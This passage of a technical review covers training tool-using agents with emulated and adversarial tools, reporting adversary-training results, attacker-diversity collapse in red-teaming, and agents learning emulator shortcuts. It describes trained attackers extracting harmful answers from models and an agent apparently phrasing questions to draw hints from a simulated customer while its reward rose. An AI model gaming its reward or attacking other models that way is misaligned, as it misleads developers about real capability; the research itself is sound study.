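A replay can still fail by chance. If the agent would succeed from that step 80 percent of the time with no notice, a harmless notice could earn a reward of about 0.2. A developer could correct for this by replaying the attempts without the notice and subtracting the failure rate of those replays. The reward also doesn't check whether the task remained possible, and the page model sometimes removes a control the agent needs.

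The table gives the percentage of 150 tasks that a judge model accepted as complete. Hashmi and colleagues prompted Kimi-K3, a frontier model, to act as the adversary and used it only for testing.

| Agent | No adversary | Trained adversaries | Prompted Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After the task stage | 79.33 | 54.34 | – |
| After both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |
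| Adversarial stage only | 76.67 | 57.04 | – |

The full procedure raised task completion by 6.44 points without an adversary and by 9.41 points against the trained adversaries. The final agent's completion rate was still 23.85 points lower against the trained adversaries than without one. Two-thirds of the gain under attack came from the task stage, which contained no attacks. But the adversarial stage alone reached almost the same score under attack as the full procedure, so the extra practice on clean tasks mainly improved clean performance.

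The prompted adversary, Kimi-K3, was much stronger than the trained ones, but this isn't evidence that prompting works better than training, because the adversaries differed in other ways. The trained adversaries had only 4 billion parameters, and they issued a request for a notice in 66.5 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for Kimi-K3. Hashmi and colleagues didn't train an agent against Kimi-K3, so we don't know whether training against the stronger adversary would have improved the agent more.

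The judge model gave all the scores under attack, based on simulated pages. Hashmi and colleagues used a real browser only for clean tasks, with a program checking the submitted form. There, the untrained agent completed 25.56 percent of the tasks and the agent from the task stage completed 44.44 percent. The gain was real, but in the simulation the judge had accepted 74.89 and 79.33 percent, partly because the page model tolerated malformed actions that the browser rejected. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent from the adversarial stage in the real browser.

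### Fixed and updated attackers

AgentSafeEvo holds the attacker's size constant. Wang and colleagues started both the attacker and the agent from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' responses, so it also acts as a tool emulator. They first fine-tuned the attacker on about 20,000 examples, half of them malicious. In one run they then froze the attacker and trained only the agent, and in the others they trained both.

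The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two safety tests and the percentage of tasks solved on ALFWorld, a text-based test of household tasks.

| Agent | Agent-SafetyBench, attacks | MSB, attacks | ALFWorld, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.11 | 60.43 | 30.28 |
| Fixed attacker | 31.01 | 38.64 | 30.89 |
| Updated attacker | 22.91 | 32.89 | 36.70 |
| Updated attacker, weighted tasks | 17.84 | 31.25 | 43.72 |

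The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because they differ only in whether the attacker kept learning. Updating the attacker lowered attack success by a further 8.10 and 5.75 points. The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout training, so fresh tasks don't explain the difference. The fixed attacker alone still achieved about 70 to 80 percent of the total reduction.

This fixed attacker had already been through specialized training, so the comparison shows the value of continued updates but doesn't show whether training works better than prompting. Misinformation, one of the six kinds of attack, is the closest to a silent fault, but the published scores don't show its effect separately.

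Wallace and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, again with malicious content. They trained agents against three attackers: a frozen prompted model, a frozen prompted model that could revise its attack after trying it on the agent, and a model trained alongside the agent. The agents facing the trained attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

Revising attacks also helps a model that is prompted rather than trained. With the same number of trials, a prompted model succeeded more often when it could revise one attack than when it made independent attempts. A prompted tool emulator could similarly try a fault on a copy of the agent, read the transcript, and then omit a different row or change the wrong value it returns before the real training attempt.

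Training has a large effect on small models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to get harmful answers out of GPT-4.1. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15.8 percent of one set of goals when prompted and 72.5 percent after training. Models whose safety training had been removed were also weak attackers, so refusals alone don't explain the low prompted score. Together with the Kimi-K3 result, this suggests that a developer should test a strong prompted model before training a small one.

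### Collapse onto a few tricks

A trained adversary tends to repeat whatever works. Suppose one fault makes the agent fail 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. If the emulator uses the more effective fault in a share $q$ of attempts, its average failure reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.1\,q$$

This is highest when $q$ is 1, so the emulator does best by never producing the other fault, even though the agent still fails on it half the time. Once the agent learns to handle the favored fault, the emulator may switch to the other, and the agent can then forget how to handle the first. Hashmi and colleagues guard against this by keeping attacks from earlier rounds in the agent's training.

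Bullwinkel and colleagues reported such a collapse when they trained attackers with GRPO. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced it in November with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defending model. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. After each of its 24 updates, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. Tava measured how much the attacks on the same goal differed by comparing their embeddings from a separate model, which placed similar texts close together.

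Over three runs, the attacks lost 37 to 39 percent of their original variety, while the share of goals on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent. One way of framing the request accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63.2 percent of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline.

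Part of the measured loss of diversity arose because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts looked more alike even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32 percent. Tava also ended the training early, after seeing interim results, and had no run with a frozen defender, so the study doesn't show that training the two models together caused the collapse. The attacks were single messages to a chatbot. A tool emulator has different options, but the same reward would also encourage repetition.

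More varied wording isn't enough to stop an attacker from relying on one strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that make an attacker's choice of words less predictable. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An emulator could likewise word a timeout in twenty ways without giving the agent anything new to practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from recent ones, but nobody has yet tested this in their system.

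Training against several agents also helps the attacker find more varied attacks. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single agent often settled on a narrow set of attacks. When they trained it against nine frozen models, it found attacks that worked on some models but not others. A developer with only one agent could train against earlier versions of that agent, though these may share the same weaknesses.

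Ordinary faults allow a simpler remedy because a developer can list the main kinds in advance. Code can then choose the kind of fault, as in Memphis, while the emulator chooses which field or call the fault affects. This prevents the emulator from producing the same kind of fault every time, though it may still repeat itself within a kind, for example by always removing the last row of a list.

### Cost, control and realism

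The table combines these results with those of earlier experiments on prompted emulators. The entries for trained emulators are inferences from attacks and generated tasks.

| | Prompted emulator | Trained emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | no training, but often a large model for every response | many attempts by the agent for each update |
| Control | the developer can read and edit the instructions | the developer sets a reward, which the emulator may satisfy in unintended ways |
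| Realism | faults are often too mild | faults drift away from real ones without a penalty or a filter |
| Variety | depends on the instructions and the model's habits | tends to shrink during training |
| Failures nobody described | some, more if it can try and revise | probably more of the difficult ones |

Most of the computing in training goes to running the agent. If the emulator proposes eight faults for a task and the agent attempts each eight times, one task takes 64 attempts. Wang and colleagues use the same attempts to update both models, which saves much of this computing. Hashmi and colleagues measured 41.54 GPU-hours for one round of their task stage, with an agent of only 4 billion parameters. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model.

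A fixed catalogue takes far fewer resources. *ENVS* (2026) trains agents to use a computer desktop and interrupts them with events from 153 small programs, 24 of which it reserves for testing. Difficult tasks get few or no interruptions, while easy ones get more frequent and more disruptive ones. This adapts the difficulty without training an adversary, but the catalogue is limited to failures its developers thought of.

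The strongest reason to train an adversary is to find such failures. On ten attack scenarios that GPT-Red wasn't trained on, it and a prompted GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. Wallace and colleagues could still steer GPT-Red's attacks after training, using examples or general guidance.

A tool emulator could expose equally unexpected weaknesses in an agent, such as ignoring the currency of a fare whenever the amount looks normal. The developer should then check the logs of real services for responses with an unexpected currency. If there are any, the developer can add the fault to the ordinary instructions at a realistic rate, and a prompted emulator can produce it without further training.

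## What the agent learns from the emulator's own habits

During training, an agent may read hundreds of thousands of emulated responses, enough to learn how the emulator writes as well as how tools fail. If the emulator words its faults in a recognizable way, the agent can learn to react to the wording without learning to notice the fault. It will then do well in training and in any test that uses the same emulator, but badly with real tools.

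### How a shortcut forms

A stylistic artifact is a pattern in emulated text that real tool output doesn't share. A shortcut is a rule that works in training because of such an artifact but fails with real tools. In an invented example, an emulator sometimes returns truncated lists of bookings, and 95 percent of them end with "We apologize for any inconvenience." Only 20 percent of real truncated lists do, because most services cut a list off without any message. The agent can detect truncation by looking for the apology, which is a shortcut, or by comparing the number of rows with the total stated in the response.

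| Rule (invented example) | Emulated faults noticed | Real faults noticed |
|---|---|---|
| React to the apology | 95% | 20% |
| Compare the rows with the total | 85% | 85% |

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever rule earns more reward, so it favors the apology. The agent could also compare the rows whenever there is no apology, but in training this isn't worth the effort. Suppose a quarter of the emulated lists are truncated and 1 percent of complete lists also contain the apology. Then

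$$\Pr(\text{truncated} \mid \text{no apology}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.99} \approx 1.7\%$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing a fault and 0.02 for comparing the rows. The comparison is then worthwhile only when more than 2.4 percent of lists are truncated, so the agent learns to trust any list without an apology. If 5 percent of real lists are truncated, about 4.1 percent of real lists without an apology are truncated. Comparing the rows of lists without an apology would then be worthwhile, but the agent has learned to skip it.

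Masking the emulator's text, as Sun and colleagues do in ZeroSearch, doesn't prevent this. It keeps the agent from learning to write like the emulator, but the agent still reads the text and bases its choices on it.

An emulator's habit can reveal a fault only if it is more common in faulted responses than in correct ones. If the emulator apologizes in every response, the apology doesn't help the agent detect faults. The risk is greatest when a program writes the correct responses and a language model writes the faulted ones, as in the training method of Chen and colleagues, because any trace of the model's style, such as a reordered field or a reformatted date, then marks the response as faulted.

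### Habits that could serve as cues

Emulators have habits that instructions don't fully remove. *PhGPO* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as its emulator. The prompt tells the model to write only the tool's output, but code still strips common explanatory openings and markdown formatting from its responses.

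Helpful hints can come from code as well as from language models. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with tools that run on a real database. When a call breaks a rule, code replaces the database's raw error with a record containing an error code, a message, the violated rule and a hint. An agent trained this way gets little practice with the cryptic errors that many real services return.

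The timing of faults could be a cue too. In *AgentRobustBench*, the runtime error always hits the agent's first tool call. An agent trained on such a pattern could learn to be careful only at the start. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) injected noise early, midway or late in a task. Midway noise hurt most of the tested models more than early or late noise did, so training with only early faults would leave out the hardest cases.

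| Habit | Evidence for it | What an agent could wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stock wording | documented: generic error messages in MCP-Persona, self-praise in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, explanatory openings in *PhGPO* | the phrase is the fault |
| Tidy formatting | markdown documented in *PhGPO*; that it differs between faulted and correct responses is conjecture | messy responses are safe, or the reverse |
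| Length | conjecture | a response of unusual length is faulty |
| Timing | documented in *AgentRobustBench*, where code sets it; conjecture for language-model emulators | only the first call can fail |
| Helpful hints | documented in Simia, Fission-GRPO and LOGIGEN | the error message will contain the fix |
| Invented rules | documented in EnvSimBench | real tools reject valid calls |
| Leaked answers | documented in GTM and in a few Fission-GRPO messages | the answer is somewhere in the response |

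The table describes how emulators and test setups behave. It doesn't show that any agent learned to rely on these habits. The clearest evidence of such learning comes from a simulated user instead of a simulated tool.

### An agent that overfitted a simulated user

In LOGIGEN, a program runs the tools and a language model plays the customer. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, changing only the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. At temperature $T$, a model that would choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$ at $T = 1$ chooses it with probability

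$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A customer is much more predictable at temperature 0.1 than at temperature 1. If the model produces one phrasing 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent at temperature 1, it produces the more common one 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.1.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. It also kept its high scores when Zeng and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

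The agent can't have earned these rewards just by sounding convincing, because the verifier compared the final database with the correct one. Zeng and colleagues think, based on the training and test curves, that the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent may instead have exploited nothing and handled GPT-4.1's replies badly because it had too little practice with other ways of talking. Under either explanation, the agent got worse at dealing with an unfamiliar customer while its training reward rose.

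The result probably carries over only partly to tools. A tool's response has to follow a format, so it leaves less room for the emulator's own style than a customer's messages, which can say almost anything. Error messages are the main exception, because they often contain free text.

### More page visits after emulated search

In the search experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team deliberately used an emulator to change an agent's habits. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. The emulator acts as the search engine, with instructions to write snippets, the short extracts under each result, that "tease information without fully answering". To get the rest, the agent has to open the page with a separate extraction tool.

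The team compared this training with training on a live search engine, using the same 35-billion-parameter agent. They tested it on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent fills in tables with facts from the web. The figures cover the first 60 training steps.

| | Before training | Emulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per attempt | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
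| Pages extracted per attempt | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Score for correct table cells | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 |

The agent trained on live search learned to open fewer pages because real snippets often contained what it needed, while the agent trained on emulated search learned to open more because the emulated snippets never did. Real search engines aren't designed to leave answers out of their snippets, so the second agent's habit of opening more pages came from the emulator.

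The habit may still be useful for WideSearch, which requires complete tables, because an agent that relies on snippets will probably miss some cells. The agent trained on emulated search scored 4.7 points higher while making about 7.5 calls per attempt instead of 5. For a question with a one-line answer, such as the year a company was founded, the extra page visits would mostly waste time.

The higher score may also come from extra search practice. In a fictional world, an agent can't answer from memory and has to search for everything, whereas an agent with live search can sometimes rely on what it already knows. The experiment changed both the snippets and the facts, so it doesn't show how much the page visits contributed.

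A developer could check whether an agent has learned the skill or only the habit by testing it on search results where half the snippets contain the full answer. An agent with the skill would open pages mainly when the snippet is incomplete, while one with only the habit would open them every time.

Fictional worlds also reduce the risk that the agent learns false things about real companies and people. An emulator that imitates the real web will state such things, and the agent may later treat them as true. Facts about an invented world are harder to confuse with real ones.

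The overall gains can't come from shortcuts that work only with an emulator, because the tests used real tools. But the agent could still have learned such shortcuts for handling faults. They would lower its overall success rate only slightly if the real tools in the test mostly worked.

The choice of emulator can greatly affect how much an agent improves. In another experiment, the team trained the same agent on 4,000 simulated office and computer environments, once with their specially trained emulator and once with a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The specialized emulator raised the agent's scores on two tests by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With the general-purpose model, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other fell by 0.1. The agent may have picked up bad habits from the weaker emulator, or the emulator's responses may have been too inaccurate to learn from.

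### Faults that were absent from training

An agent that has learned to recover from faults, and not just to recognize certain ones, should also handle faults it has never seen. *AgentRobustBench* tests this with a small agent of 3 billion parameters. It altered the agent's training tasks in 16 ways, such as adding typos to requests, rewording tool descriptions, adding duplicate tools and giving tools misleading names, but included no runtime errors. During testing, the agent's first tool call returned one of six errors, including a timeout, a rate limit and a refused login, and the agent then had one chance to recover. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent got right.

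| Training of the 3-billion-parameter agent | No error | After a runtime error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Imitating unaltered examples | 59.8 | 2.1 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, unaltered tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, altered tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Training on altered tasks left a gap about 27 percent smaller than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the original model's gap was already almost as small. Ordinary training had made the agent worse at recovering, and training on altered tasks avoided that damage and added a few points. Imitating examples in which nothing went wrong almost eliminated recovery. Training with tools that always work thus seems to give the agent a habit of having no plan for when they fail.

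The researchers attribute the improvement to persistence. In the 1,194 trials with an error, the agent trained on unaltered tasks gave up without making another call 380 times, while the agent trained on altered tasks did so about 240 times. The agent trained on altered tasks also made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428.

Each error in the test occurs once and then disappears, so repeating the right call earns full credit even after a refused login. An agent that resends the call after any error would do very well without understanding what went wrong. With a real service, it would keep sending the same expired password. To test for this, a developer could make some of the errors permanent and give the agent a login tool.

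Another result suggests that training helps agents less with kinds of faults they did not practice on. After ordinary training, agents chose correctly among tools with misleading names or descriptions in 18.8 percent of cases. Training on other kinds of alteration raised this to 23.0 percent. A training set of the same size that included misleading tools raised it to 30.3 percent, so training on only the other kinds gave about a third of that improvement.

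The training changed only the text of fixed tasks, so none of it involved emulated faults. It still shows that researchers can test an agent trained with an emulator by leaving a few kinds of fault out of training and then checking whether the agent can handle them.

### Training and test faults from similar generators

Circular evaluation, in which the test faults come from the same kind of generator as the training faults, can miss shortcuts. The clearest case is an agent trained and tested in the same emulator, as in *PhGPO*. Any habit of that emulator helps the agent equally in training and in testing.

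Chen and colleagues' NoisyAgent is a less obvious case. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes its training faults. It is tested on AgentNoiseBench, where a language model also rewrites tool responses to introduce nearly the same kinds of fault. Eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors also worked on AgentNoiseBench. NoisyAgent's main text describes synthetic training tasks, but an appendix lists training tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks on which this part of AgentNoiseBench is based.

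The overlap is only partial. Wang and colleagues derived their kinds of noise from logs of real interactions, then refined the generator's prompt to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Chen and colleagues didn't use that procedure in training. They also changed the simulated user from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in training to GPT-4.1 in their tests.

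The scores could reflect a real ability to recover from faults or familiarity with the emulator that generates them. The table gives NoisyAgent's lead, in percentage points, over the same reinforcement learning method without noise, averaged across six kinds of task.

| Agent | Lead with noise | Lead without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4.7 | 1.8 |

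NoisyAgent's lead without noise can't come from recognizing faults, because there were none. With noise, its lead is 2.5 to 2.9 points larger. Some of that increase may come from better recovery, but NoisyAgent had practiced on model-written faults throughout training, while the comparison agent first saw them in the test. A fairer comparison would give the comparison agent faults from a different source, such as a program that inserts logged error messages.

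NoisyAgent also learned to write more, even when its tools work. On retail tasks without noise, the 8-billion-parameter agent wrote about 3,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, compared with about 1,900 for the untrained model and 2,000 after training without noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that more explicit replies may reduce the need for further tool calls. The agent may instead have learned to write more because the simulated users in training were vague, or because the language model that assigned the rewards gave longer replies higher rewards.

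LOGIGEN's main result has a similar weakness. Its 32-billion-parameter agent scored 79.5 percent on τ²-Bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model that played the customer in training. GPT-5's comparison score of 80.0 percent comes from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Zeng and colleagues trained their main agent at temperature 1.0, which held up better in their own experiment, so the effect of reusing the customer model may be small.

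This concern is greatest when one model fills every role, as in the system of Tang and colleagues. If that model wrongly treats bookings as unchangeable within 24 hours of departure, it may reject a valid change as the emulator and then, as the judge, accept the agent's report that the change was impossible. Neither the rewards nor the transcripts would look suspicious.

### Tests that would reveal a shortcut

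A developer can look for artifacts before any agent trains on them. The developer collects errors of one type, such as 400 real and 400 emulated rate-limit messages, and trains a small classifier on half of them to tell real from emulated. If the classifier can't tell them apart, it will be right about 50 percent of the time on the other 400 messages, and a score above 55 percent is unlikely to be luck. All the messages must be of the same type, or the classifier may succeed only because timeouts are more common in one set. The training and test messages should also come from different services, so that the classifier can't just memorize names.

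The Qwen Team's real-or-simulated test, with a language model as the classifier, would also work on faults.

A classifier trained to tell emulated responses from real ones can pick up on differences that don't matter to the agent. If every emulated response has an extra space, the classifier will succeed, but the agent can't use the space to tell whether a response is faulty. A more direct test is to train a classifier to separate faulted from correct emulated responses using only style, such as length, punctuation and stock phrases. If it works well on emulated responses but poorly on real ones, the agent could learn to detect faults in training by a shortcut that works poorly with real tools.

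The developer can test whether an agent uses the shortcut by changing the style and keeping the fault the same. The table continues the invented booking-list example and shows the percentage of lists that each of two agents questions.

| List | Agent with the shortcut | Agent that compares rows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, no apology | 2% | 4% |
| Complete, with apology | 94% | 6% |
| Truncated, no apology | 3% | 85% |
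| Truncated, with apology | 96% | 87% |

In ordinary training, nearly all lists are either complete without an apology or truncated with one, and an agent that relies on the apology to detect truncation looks slightly better than one that doesn't. Testing the agent on complete lists with an apology and truncated lists without one exposes this shortcut. Xu and Wu's experiment with six error texts used this design and showed that wording alone can change whether an agent recovers, although their agents hadn't trained with an emulator.

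Developers can easily repeat tests with an emulator from another model family throughout training. In LOGIGEN, these tests would have given the developer reason to stop at around step 600, when the score with GPT-4.1 began to fall. Good scores with both emulators are weaker evidence, because language models from different companies may share habits, such as apologizing.

Real error messages avoid this problem. The developer can replay messages from a service's logs inside the emulated task, preferably ones that neither the emulator nor the agent saw in training. The type and duration of the fault should stay the same, so that only the wording changes. If the agent recovers from timeouts when the emulator writes the error message but not when the message comes from the logs, the wording is the likely cause.

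### Removing the cues

Removing known phrases, as PhGPO's code does, takes little effort but deals only with habits that somebody has noticed. A more general remedy is to send correct responses through the same model as the faulted ones, with an instruction to leave the content unchanged, so that both kinds carry the same traces of the model's style. The developer needs a program to check that the content of the correct responses is unchanged, or this step will add silent faults.

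The agent should still pay attention to wording, because real error messages contain useful information. It should react differently to "permission denied" and "try again in 30 seconds", for example. Each phrase should therefore be about as common in emulated faults as in real ones. In the invented example, the apology should appear in 20 percent of truncated lists. For loud faults, the simplest way to do this is to copy the text from logs.

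If no logs exist, a developer can mix emulators. Suppose three emulators put the apology in 95, 30 and 10 percent of their truncated lists, and each produces a third of the training data. An agent that reacts only to the apology would then catch just 45 percent of the faults, so comparing the rows works better. About 16 percent of the lists without an apology would be truncated, so the comparison is also worth making. All attempts at one task should use the same emulator, because otherwise an agent might score higher just by getting an easier emulator.

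Mixing emulators doesn't help with habits they all share, and a capable agent may learn to recognize each emulator and use a separate shortcut for it. Zeng and colleagues suggest using different models as simulated users, along with varied personalities and random interruptions, but their experiment varied only the temperature. A higher temperature changes how an emulator words a fault more than which faults it produces.

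An agent that trains partly with real tools may unlearn shortcuts that nobody has found. Ren and colleagues prevented a collapse by switching from GTM to the real retrieval tool after 30 steps, which suggests that this can work late in training. For payments and bookings, the real tool can be a test account or a coded copy, with a program that inserts logged errors. A shortcut such as waiting for an apology would then lower the agent's reward.
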